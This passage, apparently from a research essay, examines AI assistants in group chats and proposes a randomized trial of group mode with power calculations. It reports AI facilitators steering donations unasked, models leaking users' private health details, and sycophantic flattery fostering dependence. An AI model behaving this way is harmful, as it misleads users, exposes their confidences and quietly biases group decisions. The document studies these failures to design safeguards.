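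The facilitators also changed where the money went. Compared with groups that had no facilitator, groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less when the facilitator asked probing questions and 3.8 points less when it summarised. From the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suspect that the facilitators gave extreme proposals more weight by repeating them. This analysis was exploratory, but the same could easily happen in a quarrel. If one of Ruth's friends says Owen should pay for a new mattress and the assistant lists that among "the options so far", it begins to look like a serious proposal. Participants also reported more trust in the process in the conditions where the facilitator had influenced the result, so a group's satisfaction is poor evidence that its assistant is neutral.

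The two experiments suggest that an assistant's speaking without being asked is easier to justify when people have different information than when they only want different things. The quarrel over the pans involves some of both. The assistant could usefully ask whether anyone was away that week, but the same reasoning would not justify proposing a settlement nobody wanted.

It may also help for the assistant to say less. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote its own facilitation rules after studying 432 conversations that had used hand-written instructions. It learned to stay silent during rapid exchanges and after one member had asked another a question. In 462 new conversations, the facilitator sent 25% fewer messages, and participants reported less friction (1.42 on a five-point scale, down from 1.60) and slightly more comfort in speaking. These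 results come from comparing separate studies without random assignment, so some of the difference may come from who took part. The share of negotiations that ended in a valid agreement also fell from 84.6% to 76.8%. That drop could be due to chance, but it could also mean that restraint has drawbacks.

Message length is a simpler setting. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), pilot participants disliked the sudden floods of text from AI agents in their group discussion, so the researchers limited each message to 150 characters.

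*GroupGPT* (Shen, Shen et al., 2026) separates the decision to speak from the writing of the reply. A small model reads the last twenty messages and selects either silence or one of five kinds of intervention, such as correcting a fact or offering emotional support. A large model in the cloud writes a reply only if the small model selects an intervention. When the researchers removed the small model, users' ratings of the assistant's timing fell from 4.38 to 3.11 out of 5, although only one group of six people used each version.

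"Good timing" here partly reflects the researchers' preference. They labelled their examples to favour speaking too often over missing a chance, and by that standard GPT-4o, which tended to hold back, judged the timing correctly only 58% of the time. A designer worried about flattery should probably prefer an assistant that speaks too rarely, because one that comforts Ruth unasked while Owen is reading has more or less taken her side.

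### More messages, but between whom?

The largest deployment with published figures is on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform. *GCAgent* (Meng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 350 days in which users could create AI agents and tag them to bring them into group chats. Message volume rose by 28.8% compared with chats that had no agents. Meng and colleagues present this as evidence that the agents revived the groups, but they don't report how many of the messages came from people.

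Parisi and colleagues do report it, and their figures show why it matters. With the summarising facilitator, the average conversation grew from 15.0 messages to 18.4, while the people in it wrote 14.0:

all messages: (18.4 − 15.0) / 15.0 ≈ +23%

messages from people: (14.0 − 15.0) / 15.0 ≈ −7%

So a chat can become much busier while its members say less to each other. The effect on words was even stronger. In groups with GPT-5 mini, the AI wrote about 85% of all the words. Participants preferred GPT-5 mini and the similarly wordy Gemini to Claude Haiku, which left people more room to write.

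In GCAgent, people also have to write a message to summon an agent. In a chat that used to have 1,000 messages, 144 requests to agents and 144 replies would produce the whole 28.8% increase without any extra messages between people. The other figures suggest some extra contact between people. Groups were 4% more active, people created 6% more groups, and message readership rose by 11%. But these gains are much smaller than the rise in message volume, and people may have opened the chat to read what an agent wrote.

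The agents' purpose also matters. Users had created more than a million, and 97% were for companionship and casual conversation. Minors made up 65% of weekly users. A company may count it as engagement whether a teenager banters with an invented character or makes a friend. Someone worried about dependence should want to know how often people answer each other's messages, and whether they do so less often after the assistant joins.

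### Whether it answers one person or the group

The job-candidate experiment also compared private facilitators, which each messaged one group member, with a shared facilitator that wrote to the whole group. Both versions offered the same kinds of help. With each version, 26 of 46 groups chose the right candidate, though with so few groups the true rates could still differ quite a lot. Groups with the shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 facts about the best candidate that only one member had known, compared with 1.7 in groups without help. Groups with private facilitators averaged 1.9, which was not reliably higher than the average without help.

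Participants also rated the shared facilitator better on seven of eight questions. One person with a private facilitator complained that it "had different responses for every group member". An assistant must be able to vary its replies like this to tell Ruth and Owen separately that each was right, so visible replies are the better choice for anyone worried about flattery, even if they don't improve decisions.

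Visible replies can embarrass people. Owen may not enjoy reading "Owen, we haven't heard from you" in front of Ruth's friends, and earlier research cited in the experiment found private nudges more effective than public ones. Liu and colleagues' facilitator learned a reasonable compromise, which is to ask one person a single question in a message everyone can read. If Owen's answers get shorter each time, the assistant should stop asking him.

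### What it brings from private conversations

An assistant that remembers Ruth's private chats could avoid suggesting a house meeting on a night she works, but it could also tell Owen why she was crying on Tuesday.

*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) measured this risk in 562 invented workplace chats. A model acted as one employee's assistant and had notes from that person's earlier conversations, including details such as their health or immigration status. A colleague then asked it an ordinary work question. The researchers kept the material the same but told the models either that only this colleague would read the answer or that the whole group would. GPT-5.5 leaked private information in 14% of the one-to-one cases and 27% of the group cases. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 10% and 23%. Only one of the seven models leaked less in the group cases, and only slightly.

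A difference in setup may explain why this seems to contradict the earlier finding that GPT-5.2 kept secrets better when legitimate users were present. In the earlier test, the other users were trying to extract the secrets in separate sessions, while here nobody was trying. The model may be more likely to withhold a secret when a request is suspicious than when the fullest answer to an ordinary question includes somebody's diagnosis.

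Privacy instructions can reduce leaks, but they can also make answers less useful. GPT-5.5 leaked private information in 49% of the group cases without any special privacy instructions and in 9% with the strictest ones, while the share of useful answers fell from 82% to 66%. Many of the stronger models' leaks came after they had correctly answered questions about who should know what, so teaching them this may not be enough.

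*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) studied AI systems shared by a whole team. It found that agents leaked information more often when the information looked relevant to the task than when it was plainly unrelated. For example, colleagues scheduling a meeting need to know that someone is busy from ten to eleven, but not that the reason is a medical appointment. Adding a memory made the systems better at choosing facts that suited the task, but also made them leak more information.

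GroupGPT protects privacy differently, using a second small model to rewrite personal details in each message before it reaches the large model in the cloud. In a survey, 84% of users felt that this removed most of their private information, and it appeared to have little effect on quality. The rewriting protects Ruth from the company that runs the large model but not from Owen, who has already read her original message.

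The simplest safe setting is to keep personal memory out of the shared chat, as ChatGPT's group chats did. If Ruth wants the assistant to know about her night shifts, she can say so in front of everyone. If personal memory does get in, members can spot it when the assistant mentions something nobody has said in the chat, but they will find it harder to notice if the assistant goes easier on Ruth because of private worries it never mentions.

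### Whether members can also talk to it alone

A private channel weakens whatever protection the group provides against sycophancy, because a group member can go there for a more flattering answer. Removing the channel could do more harm than keeping it, since some people use an assistant precisely because nobody they know is reading.

In *Designing Chatbots to Treat Depression in Youth*, many participants said they would feel less anxious with a chatbot than with a human therapist, especially on sensitive topics. A review, *Chatbots to Improve Sexual and Reproductive Health*, concludes that people value chatbots' anonymity and lack of judgment particularly when the subject carries a stigma, though anonymity requires a device that nobody else uses. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* cites other research suggesting that people's distrust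 of algorithms may outweigh this advantage in healthcare. Any such advantage depends on having no human audience, and in a group chat Ruth's flatmate and friends can judge her even if the assistant doesn't.

People answer survey questions differently when others are present. *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys* reports that people generally admit to less drinking and drug use when somebody else is there, and that teenagers admit to less in front of a parent. The effect depends on who is present, since one study found that the presence of friends increased reports of drug use and another found no effect from a spouse. An audience can also affect the opinions people express. *Do Estimates of Women's Control over Income and Decisionmaking Vary* cites a study in Pakistan in which women whose interviews others could overhear expressed more favourable views of wife-beating. An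 assistant in a family chat might take such a remark as a woman's real opinion and help her tolerate abuse.

Some evidence also suggests that people can be more open in groups. FHI 360's *Learning about focus groups from an RCT* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 350 African American men in North Carolina to 40 individual interviews or 40 focus groups. Nobody asked about the men's own sensitive experiences, but these came up more often in the groups. Mental illness, for example, came up 15 times in the groups and six times in the interviews. This may be because hearing one man speak openly makes it easier for others to do the same.

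The comparison looks different per person, because the groups contained 310 men, or nearly eight each. If every man in a group had been as likely to mention mental illness as a man interviewed alone (6 out of 40, or 15%), the chance of at least one mention per group would have been:

1 − 0.85^7.75 ≈ 0.72

That would mean about 29 of the 40 groups, well above the 15 mentions the researchers counted. Men in groups had less time to talk, which explains some of the gap. The interviewer was a white woman, which may have made the men more guarded when alone with her. Even so, the experiment gives little reason to expect any particular person with a stigmatised problem to bring it to a group.

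A designer should therefore normally keep a private channel but stop information from passing between it and the group chat. The private assistant can still encourage Ruth to ask Owen for his side. The most important failure here is that someone stops asking for help, which leaves almost no trace because it produces no messages. The group chat can stay lively and friendly even when one member has nowhere to turn.

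### Who may instruct it

If anyone can change the assistant's instructions, Ruth can tell it to be firmer with Owen, but if only one person can, that person gains a quiet advantage in every later argument. Parisi and colleagues warn that facilitators could start satisfying the organisers instead of the group, and that members could learn to game them. Models often do what the person with stated authority wants when users conflict, but leaving authority unstated doesn't remove the problem, because the model then has to guess who has it.

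Publishing the assistant's instructions is an easy partial remedy. Liu and colleagues' facilitator followed 53 rules in plain language and cited the ones behind each decision, so a suspicious member could have checked them. Flatmates could write five rules and have a notice posted in the chat whenever somebody edits one. Any member should also be able to silence the assistant, because the person it treats unfairly may be the only one who wants it to stop.

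Letting members read the assistant's instructions won't reveal every kind of bias. Parisi and colleagues' facilitators took money from the Global Fund for Women without being told to. Members would have to notice for themselves that the assistant's summaries keep favouring the same person, and that person is unlikely to complain.

### Whether it has a name and a persona

People seem to like characters. On Xiaohongshu, 18 of the 20 most popular agents were for entertainment. A quarter of the people who used entertainment agents came back the next day, while only 9% did for the two practical agents in the top 20, a secretary and a question-answerer. This isn't a clean test of personality, since people may not have a question every day.

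A persona can also lead people to disclose more. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) summarises experiments in which users disclosed more after an artificial agent "disclosed" something about itself, although the benefits depended on whether the disclosure was relevant and appropriate. This might help someone raise a difficult subject in private, but in a group it might lead Ruth to say something in front of Owen that she regrets, in response to a personal detail the assistant made up. Borges and Gill also partly blame a name, a face and a continuing memory for his friends' attachment to Liv.

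The assistant still needs a label that shows what it is. In *Time to Talk* (2025), people played Mafia, a game of hidden identities, in a group chat that included an AI player. Afterwards, only 59.6% could identify the AI. Mafia players expect deception, but in a busy chat people could also mistake an assistant called "Sam" for another friend and count its opinion as another vote. A plain name like "Flat assistant" is safer. The label isn't working if people start apologising to the assistant or counting it when they vote on dinner.

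### A family chat and a work team

The settings below are for two hypothetical groups. One is a family of two parents, their fifteen-year-old daughter and a grandmother who lives with them. The other is a team of eight people who choose suppliers for a company. The settings are judgments, because most of the evidence comes from strangers who talked for a few minutes.

| Setting | Family chat | Work team |
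|---|---|---|
| Speaking unasked | Only for reminders the family has set | Only in discussions the team has marked as decisions |
| Whom it answers | Everyone, in short messages | Everyone, with questions to one named person |
| Memory | Dates and lists from this chat, which anyone can read and delete | This channel's work only, plus when people are free |
| Private channel | A separate assistant for each person, with no link to the chat | Direct messages for work, with no link to the channel |
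| Instructions | Everyone can read them, and changes need everyone's agreement | One named person edits them, and everyone sees each change |
| Name and persona | "Family assistant", with no face or life story | "Purchasing assistant", with no face or life story |

The family's assistant mostly keeps quiet because the family members have to keep living together and don't have equal power. If the parents are cross about homework and the assistant offers an opinion, the daughter faces two adults and a machine that sounds impartial. When someone asks it to judge a quarrel, it should first ask for the other person's account, and it should be willing to say that it can't tell who is right. Changing its instructions requires everyone's agreement. That would be slow in a larger group, but a family of four will rarely need to change them, and the rule prevents one parent from making the assistant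 act on their behalf. Anyone in the family can also mute it.

The settings for the daughter's private assistant are the hardest to choose. Her parents may reasonably fear that she will grow attached to it, so it has no persona either. But she is unlikely to ask about contraception or self-harm in front of her grandmother, and if her parents can read her private chats, she may not ask there either. So her parents know that she has the assistant but don't read what she writes, and it directs her to a doctor or a helpline when she needs human help. The family assistant's memory leaves out health and feelings, because people who agree to have an assistant in the chat haven't necessarily agreed to let it store what they say there.

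The work team has more to gain from an assistant that speaks up, because its members know different things. One may have heard that a supplier delivers late, while another has seen the supplier's accounts. Their situation resembles the job-candidate experiment, so the assistant may ask a quiet member what they know and argue against a choice that everyone accepted too quickly. It shouldn't repeat anyone's proposed figure until all eight members have posted their own, since repetition seems to be how the charity facilitators gave extreme proposals more weight. Before the team decides, one person checks the assistant's factual claims, and a different person can do this each week.

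The team's private channel is only for work, such as drafting an email or asking a question that feels too basic for the shared channel. Employees may well want emotional support from it too. *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being* cites a study in which workers preferred AI counsellors to human ones for talking about stress or anxiety. But MuPPET's leaks happened in simulated workplaces much like this one, and if the assistant mentions an employee's panic attacks in a scheduling thread, the disclosure can't be undone. The company should offer this support through a separate service that shares no memory with the team's assistant and that managers can't read.

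## How to test whether group mode protects people

The settings proposed for the family and the work team are judgments, because nobody appears to have run the experiment that would test them. That experiment would randomly assign people to use the same AI system alone or with friends, then compare how much the system flattered each group and how dependent each group became on it.

A trial of group mode could keep much of the design of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) and change who is in the chat. That study randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal dilemmas for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to a control group with no AI. People with the sycophantic version became nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They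 were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral version (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). All the conversations were private, so the experiment can't show whether friends reading along would have changed anything.

### Four conditions

Researchers would recruit groups of four friends and randomly assign each group to one of these conditions for twelve weeks.

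| Condition | Private AI assistant | New group chat for the four friends | AI assistant in the group chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private only | Yes | No | No |
| Group only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private plus human chat | Yes | Yes | No |

All four friends have to be in the same condition, because Owen can't share an assistant with Ruth if she is allowed only a private one. Friends also pass advice on to each other, which would make it harder to compare friends in different conditions. Health researchers have dealt with this by randomising whole social networks, as in *The effect of a social network-based intervention to promote HIV testing*, a trial among fishermen in Kenya.

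Comparing "group only" with "private only" tests the boldest claim, that people are safer using AI in a group than alone. But several things differ at once, because the group-only friends lose their private assistant, gain a shared one, and have a new reason to talk to each other.

People who share an assistant might become less lonely just because they are texting their friends. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment with 296 first-year students. Those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day for two weeks became less lonely, while those who chatted with a supportive AI "friend" did no better than those who wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Comparing "both" with "private plus human chat" rules out texting friends as the explanation, since the only planned difference is the AI in the group. Comparing "private plus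 human chat" with "private only" shows the effect of the friends' chat without AI.

The difference between "both" and "group only" shows the effect of keeping a private channel, which could be large. Ibrahim and colleagues found in another experiment that after one conversation with a sycophantic AI, people felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough. Ruth might get the AI's approval in private and never mention the pans to the group.

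Every condition should use the same model and memory setting. All four conditions include an AI assistant, so the trial couldn't show whether people would be better off without one. Adding a fifth condition with no assistant could show this, but the trial would need a quarter more participants.

### What to measure

Each week, every participant would privately describe a real disagreement or decision to the researchers, then bring it to the assistant. If a participant tells the researchers that she dreads coming home but then asks the group about a birthday present, they would know that she held something back, which they could not learn from the chat log alone.

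The main measure of flattery is the assistant's affirmation rate, the share of its replies that approve of what the person did, minus the share of human readers who approve. The readers need to judge the same questions the assistant answered, and to see the account of the other person in the quarrel if that person agrees to give one. The 39% human baseline that Cheng and colleagues found for general advice isn't a suitable comparison, because people may bring milder quarrels to a chat their friends can read. Suppose the assistant approves 70% of the time in private and 75% in the group, while readers approve 40% of the time for the private questions and 60% for the group ones. The assistant's excess approval falls from 30 points to 15, even though its affirmation rate rises.

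Cheng and colleagues also counted only replies that took a clear side. In a group, that could hide a move towards vagueness:

private: 60 approve, 40 disapprove, 0 evade → 60 / (60 + 40) = 60%

group: 30 approve, 20 disapprove, 50 evade → 30 / (30 + 20) = 60%

A trial should report all three shares and ask participants whether they felt flattered. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that none of the measures they reviewed captured how people perceive sycophantic replies. Researchers should also send identical scripted conversations to the private and group versions because, as Conlon and Schwardmann point out, what an assistant says depends on what people say to it.

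To measure over-reliance, researchers can plant wrong advice without altering the product. They could give the assistant an outdated summary of an invented tenancy contract and give participants the current contract. Each participant works alone to answer a question about the notice period, then sees the assistant's answer, discusses it if they are in a group, and answers again in private. Researchers then calculate the share of correct first answers that participants abandon. Some summaries should be accurate, so that researchers can tell whether a group is better at rejecting wrong advice or has just stopped trusting the assistant. Chat logs might provide a second measure, since *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) identified five patterns of chatbot use associated with over-reliance.

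Dependence is harder to measure. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists suitable questionnaires, including the ADS-9, which rates emotional dependence from 1 to 5. But participants in the 981-person trial by Fang and colleagues averaged only 1.45 after a week. Group mode can't reduce dependence much among people who have almost none, so a trial should recruit people who already take personal matters to an AI.

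Researchers should also observe what people do. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 2,028 UK adults could use some of their own time to say goodbye to their AI at the end. The 44% who did reported much more sadness at parting than the others. Some may have said goodbye out of politeness, but the odds of doing so were twice as high as in a parallel study in which people had talked to the AI only once. In a group, one person's goodbye could prompt the others to say it too, so each member should decide in private. To detect reliance by the group as a whole, researchers could switch off the assistant for the final week and ask the friends to plan an outing without it.

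Researchers should measure both how many hours participants spend with other people and how satisfying they find that time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed users twice, links sustained AI companionship to less human interaction and, through that, to lower well-being. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, flattery did not change how much time people spent with others but made that time less satisfying. Researchers should also record time spent in person separately from messages in the study's own chat. Otherwise the group conditions would score higher on time with others simply because the study gave them a chat.

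The last outcome is private use of AI outside the study. Ruth could be in the group-only condition and still open another assistant on her phone. Weekly usage reports from participants' phones would show much of this use. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) monitored people daily to make sure they did their assigned task. The main analysis should still count people who break the rules in their assigned condition, because they may be the ones who most want a private confidant.

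### How many groups

Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for comparing two averages:

people per condition = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² / d²

Here d is the difference the trial should be able to detect, in standard deviations. The 1.960 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.842 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. With d = 0.2, the formula gives about 393 people per condition.

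That assumes independent people, and friends are not independent. The within-group correlation measures how alike the members of a group are on the outcome. At 0, four friends are as informative as four strangers, and at 1, the other three add nothing to the first. The correction is called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6

393 × 1.6 ≈ 629 people, or 158 groups per condition

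Two main comparisons would be sensible: "group only" with "private only", and "both" with "private plus human chat". Running two tests raises the risk of a false positive, so each needs a stricter significance threshold. Some participants will also drop out, as about 16% of those in the AI conditions of the three-week experiment didn't complete all their sessions.

| Assumption added at each step | Groups per condition | People per condition |
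|---|---|---|
| Friends are independent | 99 | 396 |
| Within-group correlation of 0.2 | 158 | 632 |
| Two main comparisons, each tested at 2.5% | 191 | 764 |
| 16% of groups drop out | 227 | 908 |

The last row comes to 3,632 people across four conditions. If people drop out individually rather than as whole groups, only about half the groups will still have all four members at the end (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50), so researchers need to decide beforehand how to handle a group of three.

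The inputs are illustrative. Ibrahim and colleagues found a difference of about 0.2 between a deliberately sycophantic AI and a neutral one, and group mode may well change flattery by less. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take 628 groups instead of 158. The correlation could also be wrong. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives 0.00 to 0.20 as the usual range, but those figures are for students in the same class, not friends who have all read the same replies.

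Use of other assistants would weaken the result further. If a fifth of the group-only participants use another assistant privately and get no protection, a true effect of 0.2 would be measured as 0.16 on average. The trial would then need about 1.56 times as many groups (1 / 0.8²).

These calculations also help in judging a company's claim. A company that tested only about 393 people per condition in groups of four, and allowed for the grouping in its analysis, would have roughly a 60% chance of detecting the effect instead of 80%. If it ignored the grouping, its risk of a false alarm would rise from 5% to about 12%. If it reported "no difference" in dependence, the confidence interval would show how large a benefit or harm was still plausible. Even with 158 groups per condition, the interval would extend about 0.14 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so a result of zero would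 be compatible with a small benefit or a small harm.

### How much flattery the group can reach

Even a convincing effect inside the group chat might barely change how much flattery people get overall. Suppose 10% of personal conversations move into a group and flattery halves there:

fall in total flattery = 0.10 × 0.50 = 5%

These inputs are also illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the conversations that move contain as much flattery as those that stay, which may not hold. Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), reports sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. If the conversations that moved were all about relationships, the fall would be 0.10 × (25 / 9) × 0.50, or about 14%. If people mostly moved questions that attract half the average flattery, it would be 2.5%. The second case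 seems more likely to me, given what people hold back when friends are reading.

The calculation also depends on group conversations replacing private ones. If someone has 100 private conversations and adds ten in a group, each half as flattering, total flattery rises by 5% while the average per conversation falls by about 4.5%. A company could then truthfully report a lower rate of flattery even though its users received more of it. The trial should therefore count conversations as well as rate them, and the "both" condition would show how many move from private chats to the group.

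Improving the model affects every conversation, including those people wouldn't have in front of a friend. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. If a new model cut flattery by 50% in every conversation, the total would fall ten times as much as in the first calculation.

### Testing the product people use

It would be much cheaper to test the model through its application programming interface (API), the connection developers use, than through the app. But the results may not match what app users get. Alek Klem and Uwe Peters tested this in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* by sending the same Reddit quarrels to four models through both the API and the consumer app. Among other things, they measured how often a model judged both people not at fault when given each side of a quarrel separately.

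| Model | Cleared both people, API | Cleared both people, app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

The differences are large, and DeepSeek's is in the opposite direction, so researchers can't apply a standard correction to API results. In an earlier comparison that Klem and Peters discuss, Kirgis and colleagues measured open praise in long conversations. GPT-4o gave more of it through the API than in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 gave about the same amount in both.

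Klem and Peters didn't establish why the app and the API differ. Apps often add their own instructions, safety filters and memory, and a group product would add rules about when to speak and whom to answer. Testing a model by pasting a four-person transcript into an API leaves all of that out. The 24-point gap between ChatGPT's app and its API could easily be larger than any effect of adding friends to the conversation.

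The study covered single private messages, so it doesn't show how group versions differ from the API. Its other measures, such as whether a reply accepted the user's framing of a quarrel, also relied on GPT-4o as the judge. In a sample where two human raters agreed with each other, the raters found that 30% of replies accepted the user's framing, while GPT-4o put the figure at 52%. A trial of group mode therefore needs human raters for at least a good part of its transcripts.

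Products also change during a study. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model on May 5, 2026, partway through Klem and Peters's data collection, so they had to select the old one manually to finish. A trial should run all its conditions at the same time and record the model version for every conversation. If "private only" ran in spring and "group only" in autumn, a new model could account for the whole difference between their results. The researchers would also want a promise that the product will stay available until the trial ends, since OpenAI began winding down its group chats less than eight months after launching them.

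### Results that would mislead

Recruiting groups of four friends excludes anyone who doesn't have three friends to ask, and the groups that volunteer will probably be closer than most, so they may be unusually willing to tell Ruth that she went too far. The UBC researchers similarly warn that their students have many chances to meet people, and suggest that AI companions might be more valuable to someone isolated. It would be better to start with people who already confide in an AI, ask each to invite three friends, and publish how many couldn't or wouldn't. If most would rather not invite friends, that is an important finding about group mode, even if it works well for the rest.

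Short trials favour whatever is pleasant at first. Kirk and colleagues compared versions of an AI that sought a relationship with the user with versions that avoided one. The relationship-seeking versions were initially 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the gap shrank to 4 by the twentieth session. People's sadness at parting with the AI grew over the same four weeks, mainly in the last one, when they were about to lose it. A one-week trial would have captured the early appeal but missed most of the attachment. I chose twelve weeks as a compromise between the risk of missing such slow effects and the cost of keeping thousands of people in a study. The eight-week persuasion experiment suggests that this length is feasible.

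Satisfaction with the assistant is a poor outcome measure because people like being flattered. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of an assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. If Owen's objections make the shared assistant less agreeable, Ruth may rate it lower for that reason, even though it is doing her more good.

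Researchers can also replace the friends with language models, which don't drop out and cost very little. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) simulates a class of students who consult an AI. Such simulations can help researchers find faults in their instructions before they recruit anyone. But a simulated Owen doesn't have to share a kitchen with Ruth tomorrow, so his willingness to contradict her reveals little about whether the real Owen would. He may also have the same blind spots as the assistant, especially if both run on the same model. And the simulation leaves out the possibility that Ruth asks the question again on another phone.
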